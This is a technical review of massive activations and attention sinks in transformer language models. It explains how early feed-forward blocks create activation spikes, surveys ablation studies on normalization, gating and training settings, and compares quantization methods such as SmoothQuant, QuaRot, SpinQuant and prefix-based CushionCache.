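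Several other properties that Sun and colleagues described also have exceptions. The values keep growing from layer to layer in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models, which normalize each block's output as well as its input. In Falcon-7B and the two larger Gemma 3 models, massive activations also occur on meaningful words such as "polished" and "cold". Gemma-7B and the Gemma 2 models have them only when the text starts with the opening marker. Without it, Gemma-7B's perplexity rises from 6.4 to about 311 million. But all the models that have massive activations have few of them, in very few fixed dimensions.

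When Owen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the explicit bias on 50 billion tokens, the extra keys and values again greatly reduced the largest activations. But the model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation. This difference could not be seen in the 2024 study's equal scores on held-out text. The bias did not work well in a larger, Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, where the largest value rose from 1,416 to 1,512 and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 50.3% to 49.6%. Heads attended to the extra key from layer 3 to layer 6, then went back to attending to the opening marker.

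Owen and colleagues count the Llama result as a failure, but their own figures leave some doubt. The median activation rose from 0.8 to 3.1, so if both figures describe the same hidden state, the largest value fell from about 1,800 times the median to about 490 times, which is below the threshold of 1,000 in the definition they use. But the largest value did not shrink, so it would still be a problem for number formats with a narrow range.

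Another attempt to make massive activations unnecessary also failed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with 160 million and 290 million parameters that have a separate, protected channel for the information used to predict the next word. An outlier still appeared in this channel, in a fixed dimension at the first token, and it grew stronger under pressure to keep the channel sparse. The channel should have stayed free of massive activations if they arose only because the residual stream is used for too many things. The result suggests that the values serve some purpose during training, although a mere side effect of training could also reappear this way.

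## How one early layer makes the spikes, and whether sinks need them, 2024 to 2026

Many models fail when researchers remove their massive activations, but those tests did not show how the activations arise. Several teams have since traced them to one early feed-forward block, or occasionally two. The teams disagree about what triggers that block and whether attention sinks depend on its output.

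### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues recorded the three largest magnitudes in the residual stream after every block of several Llama and Qwen models, along with each block's own output. They found the same rise, plateau and fall that Sun, Chen and colleagues had described in Llama-2-7B. A step-up block near the start causes the rise, and a step-down block near the end causes the fall. The table numbers the blocks from 1. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, so attention blocks have odd numbers and feed-forward blocks have even numbers.

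| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

The step-up blocks in the table, which write the extreme values into the stream, are all feed-forward blocks. The middle blocks write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same hidden dimensions, so the totals barely change until a step-down block cancels the extreme values by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. This cancellation probably matters for the prediction made at the spike token, because the final normalization would otherwise shrink the rest of that token's vector almost to zero.

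Massive activations can return after they fall. Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B produces them again at the first token in its last two layers, but could not explain why.

### A block that squares its input

The output of a SwiGLU block can grow with the square of its input, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out when this happens in Llama 2 7B. They found that for spike tokens in the step-up block, the SiLU function leaves the vector it acts on almost unchanged. If SiLU$(x)$ is replaced by $x$, the block's output in hidden dimension $k$ becomes

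$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i^{\top}\tilde h)(u_i^{\top}\tilde h) = \tilde h^{\top}U_k\tilde h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,g_i u_i^{\top},$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Only the symmetric part of $U_k$ affects the result, so let $S_k=\tfrac12(U_k+U_k^{\top})$. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_r$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, which gives

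$$\tilde h^{\top}S_k\tilde h=\sum_r \lambda_r\,(s_r^{\top}\tilde h)^2.$$

In the dimensions that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue is far larger than all the others, so a single term is enough. Call its eigenvalue $\lambda$ and its eigenvector $s$. RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$ once the gain is absorbed into the weights. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$, then $s^{\top}\tilde h=\sqrt d\cos\theta$ and

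$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda\,d\cos^2\theta.$$

(The last line of the derivation in the preprint drops the square and gives $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$.)

The square makes the block highly selective. If $d$ is 4,096 and $\lambda$ is 1, a vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$, so the output is about 1. At a cosine of 0.1 the output is 41, at 0.5 it is 1,024, and at 0.8 it is 2,621. Most tokens pass through the block with ordinary values, while a token that points roughly along $s$ gets a value in the thousands.

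All the affected dimensions in Llama 2 7B have nearly the same $s$, so they spike together. Each has its own eigenvalue $\lambda$, and the ratios between these eigenvalues determine the ratios between the massive activations. Since the square is never negative, each activation has the same sign as its $\lambda$. This would explain why one of the two main values in Llama 2 7B is always positive and the other always negative.

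The dominant direction comes from the weights. For one pair of rows $g$ and $u$, the symmetric part of $gu^{\top}$ has just two nonzero eigenvalues at most,

$$\tfrac12\big(g^{\top}u \pm \|g\|\|u\|\big).$$

If the rows are perpendicular, these have equal size and opposite signs. If the rows point the same way, one is zero and the other is $\|g\|\|u\|$, which leaves a single direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the important rows in Llama 2 7B are nearly parallel, and that unusually large entries of $W_{\text{down}}$ multiply their product.

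In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already reported such entries, which they called "super weights". They showed that deleting just one can ruin a model's ability to generate text, and they linked super weights to extreme activations. The quadratic formula offers a possible explanation, because if one term dominates the sum for dimension $k$, deleting that term's entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ removes most of the massive activation.

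### Why almost any word spikes in first position

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each token in a model's vocabulary at the start of a text to see which ones trigger the block. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens became spike tokens. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tested and reached 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. The same tokens rarely spiked in later positions. Most of the tokens that did not spike at the start were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had hardly changed since training began.

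The causal mask is part of the explanation. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1 and the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map,

$$F_{\text{attn}}(\tilde h_1)=\Big(\sum_{j}W_V^{(j)}W_O^{(j)}\Big)^{\!\top}\tilde h_1,$$

where $j$ runs over the heads. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map steers the first token toward $s$. The causal mask guarantees that a given word at the start receives the same treatment in every text. It does not by itself explain why 31,887 different embeddings should all end up pointing in roughly the same direction, or why training chose that direction.

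Full stops and line breaks spike in a similar way. Their embeddings align closely with the gains of an early RMSNorm, so they leave it with unusually large values. In many heads, these tokens then attend mainly to themselves, almost as a first token does. This account doesn't explain why only the first full stop spikes in Llama 2 7B. A later full stop might attend to the earlier one, since the two have similar keys.

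### The dispute over the trigger

Mao and colleagues tested whether SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged in other models. They compared the vector before and after SiLU at the first token of random five-token sequences. If SiLU changed nothing, both measures in the table would be 1.

| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
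| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They concluded that only Llama-2-7B roughly meets the condition. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had shown it only for that model and expected the details to differ in others, so the result limits how widely their derivation applies but doesn't contradict their measurements.

Mao and colleagues also proposed a simpler trigger, a single hidden dimension in the step-up block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this "gating channel" is dimension 894, which averages about 8.8 at spike tokens. In one of their sequences, no other dimension of the first token's input exceeded 2 in magnitude, and dimension 894 was between −0.8 and 1.03 at the other four tokens. The model's largest massive activations are around 400.

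To check that the dimension itself was responsible, they fed the block random vectors, moving each vector's largest entry to a chosen dimension. The output contained massive activations when that dimension was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. With more extreme random inputs, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400.

They proved that if one input dimension $i$ has value $x$ and the others stay fixed, then for large positive $x$ the block's output approaches

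$$x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j, \qquad \alpha_j=\max\!\big(W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)},0\big)\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\,\|w_j\|.$$

Here $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, and $\omega_j$ is the same column scaled to length 1. SiLU removes every term whose gate weight is negative. For dimension 894, column 1417 accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients $\alpha_j^2$. That column already has the shape of the massive activations, with a few large entries and thousands of small ones, so the block's output is mostly that column multiplied by $x^2$. In the other five models, two or three similar columns share this role. The trigger must be strongly positive in the Llama-based models and strongly negative in Qwen2.5, QwQ and Ministral.

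The two accounts have more in common than the dispute suggests. The output grows quadratically in both, and a single input dimension is a special case of a direction. The test on the whole vector is stricter than the mechanism requires, because SiLU can change most of a vector and leave the few entries that produce the spike almost unchanged. The formula from Mao and colleagues is more general because it allows SiLU to remove terms, and it explains why the trigger works with only one sign.

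Their last experiment casts doubt on the idea that the gating channel controls everything. They overwrote dimension 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The token's average share was 0.89 at the natural value and stayed there until they lowered the value below about −2.5. A value near 1, which is normal for other tokens, left the sink intact. A large value is enough to produce a spike in random vectors, but the first token evidently does not need a large value to act as a sink. Below −7.5 the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 0.46, compared with the 0.29 that the first token of a ten-word text would get if all attention were equal.

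Shi and colleagues also trace massive activations to one layer (layer 7 in Qwen3-4B). They emphasize the RMSNorm just before that layer's feed-forward block. Its output vector for the first token is much longer than for other tokens and is concentrated in dimensions with large gains. RMSNorm without gains gives every token's vector the same length, so the gains must cause the difference. This could also be how a gating channel becomes large, though neither team tested this.

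When Shi and colleagues removed this RMSNorm, the massive activations became much smaller but remained. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large values still appeared in the middle layers and then faded. This is evidence against the claim that a single layer creates them, because other blocks could evidently produce large values without that feed-forward block.

Researchers also disagree about where the source is in Llama-3.1-8B and models trained from it. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 of the instruction-tuned version. Mao and colleagues place it in the second layer of DeepSeek-R1-8B, which DeepSeek made by further training Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning rarely moves massive activations, so the teams probably define the start of the rise differently. In Llama 3.1, the first token's vector keeps growing for several layers.

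### A fixed key for the sink heads

Normalization turns a spike token into an input that attention heads can easily detect. Because RMSNorm limits the magnitude of every coordinate to $\sqrt d$, values in the thousands shrink to a few dozen, and the other coordinates shrink almost to zero.

This also makes different spike tokens look alike. Suppose two tokens in Llama 2 7B start with unrelated vectors of length 13, so their cosine similarity is 0. The step-up block then gives both tokens the model's average massive activations, 2,557 and −1,507. If their other coordinates remain unrelated, the cosine becomes

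$$\frac{2{,}557^2+1{,}507^2}{2{,}557^2+1{,}507^2+13^2}\approx 0.99998.$$

After normalization, the next attention block receives almost the same sparse vector for both tokens, whatever words they represent.

The spike tokens' keys are therefore nearly constant as well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy one or two dimensions of a head's key space. They argue that in a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens align better with the spike tokens' keys than with the keys of other ordinary tokens. In other heads the queries do not align this way, which would explain why the same spike token is a sink in only some heads.

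The evidence offered for this alignment includes a two-dimensional t-SNE map of queries and keys from one sink head and one other head. The map illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods while distorting distances, and attention depends on dot products rather than distances.

Shi and colleagues go further and conclude that sinks originate in the layer that creates the massive activations. But their attention maps already show a sink in that layer's attention block, which runs before its feed-forward block. They attribute this early sink to a direction already present in the residual stream. If they are right, the first token can become a sink before it has a massive activation.

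They also set the dimensions with the largest RMSNorm gains to zero in the first token's attention input. This weakened the sinks and raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9. The same change without further training slightly lowered all five scores of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. When they instead zeroed the dimensions with the largest magnitudes, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, about the level of guessing. Qwen3-4B therefore relies on its massive activations, but another model might learn to make sinks without them.

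### Sinks without spikes

To find out, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch many times, changing one part of the setup in each run. They report training on 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, come to 10 billion.

The tables below give three measurements for each run. The sink ratio uses Gu and colleagues' 30% criterion, but a head counts if any token in the first half of a 64-token text meets it. The spike is the largest activation in the model.

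| Normalization or feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (pre-norm, SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Two-layer GeLU feed-forward block | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
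| Single linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The normalization runs are the clearest evidence that sinks don't need massive activations. An extra RMSNorm on each block's output reduces the spike by 86% and hardly changes the sink ratio. Ignoring the gain, each block can then add at most $\sqrt{4{,}096}=64$ to any coordinate, so a step-up block can no longer produce a spike of 520 alone, and reaching that value would take at least nine blocks.

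DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value can't shrink the others. A massive activation would no longer produce a sparse, constant vector, and the model with DynamicTanh develops almost none. Yet it has more sinks than the standard model. The first token is still the usual sink, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not identify how the heads distinguish it from other tokens.

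The feed-forward runs also show that models can produce massive activations without the quadratic mechanism. GeLU grows in proportion to its input for large values, yet the model that uses it still reaches 3,369. Even the model without feed-forward blocks reaches 637, by accumulating large values over several layers. Squaring is still the usual way for a SwiGLU model to produce a massive activation quickly.

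### Gates, head size and training settings

Gates affect both phenomena, but only if they can respond to the text. The table compares several forms of gated attention.

| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Depends on current hidden state, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Depends on current hidden state, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
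| Depends on current hidden state, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Learned constant, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sinks almost disappear when each head has its own gate, which can turn the head off when its output isn't needed. A gate shared by all heads can't turn off individual heads, and most of the sinks remain, even though the spike falls by more than 90%. This supports the view that sinks are a substitute for gating individual heads. No gate removes large values completely, and the lowest spike is still 186.

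Sinks and spikes both increase with head size. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues increased the dimensions per head from 8 to 128, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% to 46.0% and the spike from 291 to 3,818. They attribute this to larger heads having more room to separate the sink's key from the others. When they kept the total size of attention fixed, using fewer, larger heads also produced more sinks.

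Training settings can also decouple spikes from sinks. In the runs with a minimum context length, the team computed the loss only at later positions, so the model never had to predict a token from a short context.

| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (positions 1 to 4,096, weight decay 0.1) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Positions 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
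| Positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| Positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

When models train without short contexts, the sink ratio collapses while the spike grows to as much as 11 times its usual size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words by letting them ignore distant ones. However, they measured the ratio on 64-token texts, and these models received no training signal for predictions at such early positions, so the heads may behave differently there than in long texts. The result shows that a huge activation doesn't guarantee sinks in short texts, but it doesn't rule out sinks in long ones.

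Removing weight decay more than triples the spike and lowers the sink ratio. This makes sense because, after normalization, further growth in a value that already dominates its vector makes little difference. Gu and colleagues had also found fewer sinks without weight decay, in much smaller models. Doubling the training data halves the spike and produces more sinks.

### Active and dormant heads

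A toy experiment had already separated sinks from massive activations. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial text with a 64-character vocabulary. Each character usually depended only on the previous one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters, however, the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger.

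In a one-layer model, the feed-forward block learned the probabilities and the single attention head did the copying. The head was active at trigger characters, where it attended to the previous position. Everywhere else it was dormant and attended to the marker at the start of the text, which had a small value vector. This model had a sink but no massive activation.

Guo and colleagues explain how the sink develops by mutual reinforcement. A small value vector makes the marker a harmless place to attend, so training raises its attention score. As more attention goes there, training shrinks the value vector further. In a simplified model they proved that while the value vector stays small and constant, the score $\alpha$ grows logarithmically over training time $t$. Its rate of change is approximately

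$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=c\,e^{-2\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{2\alpha}\approx 2ct \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha\approx\tfrac12\log t+\text{constant}.$$

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps therefore adds only about 1.15 to the score. In this toy model, the gradient keeps widening the gap between the sink and other tokens, as Bondarenko and colleagues had suggested it would, but it does so more and more slowly.

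In this task, massive activations appeared only in models with at least three layers. When Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer model with SGD instead of Adam, the massive activations disappeared but the sinks remained. When they replaced softmax with ReLU, both disappeared.

In one deeper model, removing the whole first layer eliminated both the massive activations and the sink in the next attention block. This suggests that a model that has massive activations can rely on them for its sinks, even if a different training method would have produced sinks without them. But removing the layer also removes everything else it computes, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the massive activations.

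Real models show some of the same behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, head 25 of layer 16 is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. Zeroing its output clearly worsens predictions on code but hardly affects those on Wikipedia. A sink in this head therefore indicates that the head contributes little on the current text. Deleting heads because they seem dormant on one kind of text could harm performance on another.

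Guo and colleagues also examined saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo-7B over about 449,000 training steps. In one late layer, the share of attention going to sink tokens rose quickly and then settled above 90%, but the length of the first token's vector kept growing in proportion to the number of steps. If this growth served only to strengthen the sink, it should have slowed once attention levelled off.

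### Which causes which during training?

Attention sinks might also contribute to massive activations. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) show that under a causal mask, sinks can concentrate the error signals that backpropagation sends from a model's output back to its weights. They call this effect gradient sinks. Many later tokens use a sink's key and value, so many error signals return through that token. This could lead training to change the first token's vector more than any other.

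In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026) propose that models mix information between tokens broadly in the early layers, do compressed computation with little mixing in the middle, and refine the result selectively at the end. They propose that massive activations control both the compression and the attention pattern. The three phases match the rise, plateau and fall in the residual stream, but the 7-billion-parameter models with strong sinks and small spikes show that massive activations can't be the only way to control attention.

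*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), a theory paper from the machine learning conference ICML, holds that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, as Barbero and colleagues had argued, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. Without massive activations, a head that attends to a sink would copy some of the sink's content into every other token.

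One of the paper's interventions supports this. When massive activations are fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector can bring the sinks back. A sink seems to need a value vector that does no harm, and a massive activation is one way to provide it. Consistent with this, when Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra key with a value of zero, that key replaced the first token as the sink.

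The theory also predicts that gates can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The ablations by Sun, Canziani and colleagues fit this prediction only when all heads share one gate; with separate gates, the sink ratio fell below 7%. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a sink, since Fesser and colleagues found that gating removes do-nothing sinks but increases the number of broadcast sinks.

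### Spikes just before full attention

Hybrid models offer a further test because only some of their layers use softmax attention. The others use linear attention, which summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size state and has no softmax weights that must sum to one. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of linear attention at two model sizes.

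In each model tested with one full-attention layer in every 12, the sink token's largest value peaked immediately before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases. The 500 test texts included prose, mathematics and code. In one model with 1.3 billion parameters, layer 11 wrote a large value into a single coordinate of the token, the token became a sink in layer 12's full attention, and layer 12 then mostly cancelled the value.

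The values last longer when full-attention layers are closer together. Su, Sun and colleagues measured the average magnitude between two peaks as a percentage of the smaller peak. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it was 7% to 27% with one full-attention layer in 12 and 78% to 93% with one in three. The long plateau in ordinary transformers may therefore be a series of such peaks with no gap between them, since there is little reason to cancel a value that the next layer uses again.

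To test whether full attention determines where the peak occurs, they trained models with 340 million parameters and a single full-attention layer, placed early, in the middle or late. The peak moved with the layer each time. This is stronger evidence than the correlation in finished models, because only the layer's position changed. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models from four families, with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters. The size of the peaks did not rise steadily with model size.

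Adding gates to the full-attention layers made the peaks much smaller, but a weak peak remained throughout training. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates, show the same pattern. Both results are consistent with the values near 200 in the gated 7-billion-parameter models.

These hybrids also depend on the values they create. Su, Sun and colleagues zeroed the four largest coordinates of the first token before every full-attention layer in six models. Average accuracy on ten tests fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. The largest drops were on tests of finding information in a long text, one of which fell from 36.9% to 4.3%, while PIQA fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. They also tried zeroing four random coordinates in two of the models, which did almost no harm.

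Zeroing large coordinates also makes the remaining ones bigger after RMSNorm, which could have caused the damage by itself. To check this, the team kept RMSNorm's denominator at its original value, and accuracy still fell substantially. The full-attention layers therefore use the massive activations directly, and not only through their shrinking of the rest of the vector.

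## Quantization methods that cope with outliers, 2022 to 2026

Models depend on their extreme values, so engineers can't clip those values to run a model in 8 or 4 bits. LLM.int8() kept the outlier dimensions in 16 bits, which preserved accuracy but was often slower than not rounding at all. Most later methods round the inputs to every large matrix multiplication, but first move the extreme values to where they cause less rounding error.

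### Why a recipe can work on one model and fail on a larger one

ZeroQuant, an 8-bit method from 2022, gives each token its own scaling constant. According to the SmoothQuant paper by Xiao and colleagues, ZeroQuant works well on models with 350 million and 6 billion parameters, but on OPT-175B it lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 66.9% to 35.8% and raised perplexity from 10.99 to 84,648.

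As Dettmers's example with −67 showed, a single large value can ruin absmax rounding. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, the largest magnitude is typically about 3.8, which gives an 8-bit step of 0.03. Changing one coordinate to 60 raises the step to 0.47 and makes the typical rounding error about 16 times larger. The average magnitude rises only from 0.80 to 0.81, so an engineer monitoring averages would barely notice the change. With 4 bits, which allow only the integers from −7 to 7, the step is 60/7 ≈ 8.6. Every value with magnitude below 4.3 then rounds to 0, which usually includes all the other 4,095 coordinates.

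A quantization recipe tuned on a model with small outliers can fail on one with large outliers, even if the two models look alike on average. Model size alone does not determine whether a recipe fails, since ZeroQuant reduced BLOOM-176B's average accuracy on four tests only from 68.2% to 67.4%.

### Moving scale from activations into weights

SmoothQuant relies on outlier dimensions having similar values at every token. In OPT-13B, Xiao and colleagues found a few dimensions with magnitudes above 70 throughout the text, while the weights were fairly uniform. Giving each dimension its own scaling constant preserved almost all of the accuracy in OPT-66B, with an average of 69.4%, compared with 69.5% in 16 bits and 32.9% with one constant per token. But fast 8-bit hardware can't apply a different constant to each term of the sums in a matrix multiplication.

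SmoothQuant instead divides each dimension of the activations by a factor $s_j$ before rounding and multiplies the matching row of the weights by the same factor:

$$Y=\big(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\big)\big(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\big), \qquad s_j=\frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

Here $X_j$ is column $j$ of the activations and $W_j$ is row $j$ of the weights. The product is unchanged. Engineers estimate the maxima from sample texts (512 sentences in the paper) and usually build the division into the preceding normalization step, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

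The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the range moves into the weights. At 0.5, the activations and weights in dimension $j$ end up with the same maximum, $\sqrt{\max|X_j|\max|W_j|}$. Suppose activations reach 60 in an outlier dimension and 3 in an ordinary one, and both weight rows reach 0.5. After smoothing, the activations reach 5.5 and 1.2, so the ratio between them falls from 20 to its square root, about 4.5. The maxima of the two weight rows now differ by the same factor. Eight bits can then represent both matrices reasonably well.

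On OPT-175B, the fastest version of SmoothQuant scored 66.8% on the seven tests, almost the same as the 16-bit model. This version uses one constant per tensor, fixed in advance (static quantization) rather than computed while the model runs (dynamic quantization). It processed one batch of texts on OPT-13B in 112 milliseconds, compared with 153 in 16 bits and 237 with LLM.int8().

The best $\alpha$ varies between models. It was 0.5 for OPT and BLOOM, 0.75 for GLM-130B, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the Llama-2, Falcon, Mistral and Mixtral models. OPT-175B kept its accuracy only when $\alpha$ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so a value chosen for another model could make it less accurate.

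SmoothQuant also works poorly at 4 bits, where neither the activations nor the weights can accommodate much extra range. It raises the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.47 to 83.12 in a comparison published with the rotation method QuaRot.

Massive activations cause a different problem because they break the assumption that a dimension's values are similar in magnitude across tokens. If one token has a huge value in dimension $j$, that value alone determines $s_j$. Dividing by $s_j$ shrinks every other token's value in that dimension too, so the huge value remains far larger than the rest.

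### Rotating the outliers away

Rotation spreads a large coordinate over all the others. Anthropic's experiments had shown that rotating the residual stream and correcting the weights leaves a model's output unchanged. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used such rotations to make 4-bit rounding possible.

They rotate with Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude, $1/\sqrt d$. The smallest one, and the rule for doubling its size, are

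$$H_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad H_{2d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}H_d&H_d\\H_d&-H_d\end{bmatrix}.$$

This structure speeds up multiplication, which takes about $d\log_2 d$ operations instead of $d^2$. QuaRot also flips the signs of randomly chosen coordinates first. Most of the rotation can be merged into the weights in advance. The nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block prevents this for the input to $W_{\text{down}}$, so the model has to rotate that vector at run time. A similar step precedes the attention output matrix. In the paper's benchmarks of 4-bit layers, these extra rotations added little to the running time.

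The table shows the effect of rotating the earlier vector, which has one entry of 60 and 4,095 Gaussian entries. At width 4,096, a Hadamard matrix spreads the 60 evenly, shifting every coordinate up or down by $60/64\approx0.94$. The other entries still combine into roughly Gaussian values with variance 1. A random rotation spreads the 60 unevenly, so the largest coordinate is typically a little higher than with a Hadamard matrix.

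| | Original | Hadamard rotation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude | 60 | about 4.6 | about 5.2 |
| 4-bit step | 8.6 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Share of coordinates rounded to 0 | almost 100% | 17% | 21% |
| Typical error per coordinate | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Rotating the vector reduces its largest entry from 60 to about 5, so the 4-bit step shrinks from 8.6 to less than 1. Rotating the rounded vector back does not change the length of the error, so the improvement remains in the original coordinates.

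Ashkboos and colleagues gave each token its own constant and rounded the weights, the activations, and the stored keys and values to 4 bits. They rounded the weights with GPTQ, which compensates for errors during rounding. The table shows WikiText perplexity.

| Model | 16-bit | QuaRot, 4-bit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 6.10 | 12% |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.88 | 5.40 | 11% |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.32 | 3.79 | 14% |
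| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 8.16 | 33% |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.86 | 6.66 | 133% |

QuaRot worked about equally well on all three sizes of Llama 2. In Llama 3, it harmed the larger model much more than the 8B model, lowering the larger model's average accuracy on six tests from 79.9% to 69.2%. Someone who had tested only the Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B would not have expected this drop. The team concluded that Llama 3 is more sensitive to quantization than Llama 2, but did not identify the cause.

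The choice of rotation also affects the quantized model's performance. At 4 bits, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 7.45 with random orthogonal matrices and 6.10 with Hadamard matrices. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations on the same model. Average accuracy on reasoning tests was 13 points higher with the best rotation than with the worst, and it varied by up to 6 points even among random Hadamard matrices.

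SpinQuant learns its rotation by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the rotation for 100 steps to reduce the rounded model's loss on 800 text samples. This brought 4-bit Llama-2-7B to an average accuracy of 64.0%, compared with 66.9% in 16 bits. The samples and the perplexity test both came from WikiText, so SpinQuant's perplexity scores may be slightly too low. Learning the rotation takes 13 minutes for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 3.5 hours for Llama-2-70B.

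Rotation handles outlier dimensions well but only partly helps with massive activations, because it mixes coordinates only within each token. The input to $W_{\text{down}}$ in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 coordinates, so rotation turns a value of 1,500 there into about $1{,}500/\sqrt{11{,}008}\approx14$ in every coordinate, which is still hundreds of times larger than the values at ordinary tokens.

### Keeping the spike in a fixed prefix

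Another way to deal with massive activations is to confine them to a few tokens that never need rounding. Son, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, place a short prefix before every text. They compute and store its keys and values once, and later tokens use the prefix as their attention sink.

CushionCache builds a prefix one token at a time, choosing the token that most reduces rounding error on a sample text. It stops when another token would cut the error by less than half. It then trains the prefix's stored keys and values to reduce both the rounding error and the prediction loss.

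The next table shows WikiText perplexity with 8-bit weights and activations. The three middle columns use one fixed constant per tensor.

| Model | 16-bit | Plain rounding | SmoothQuant | Prefix | One constant per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 9,250 | 15,440 | 5.98 | 5.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.13 | 9,759 | 14,023 | 7.41 | 6.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 85.5 | 618 | 5.84 | 5.30 |
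| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.45 | 10.85 | 11.00 | 11.20 |
| BLOOM-7B | 11.37 | 11.93 | 11.55 | 11.50 | 11.47 |

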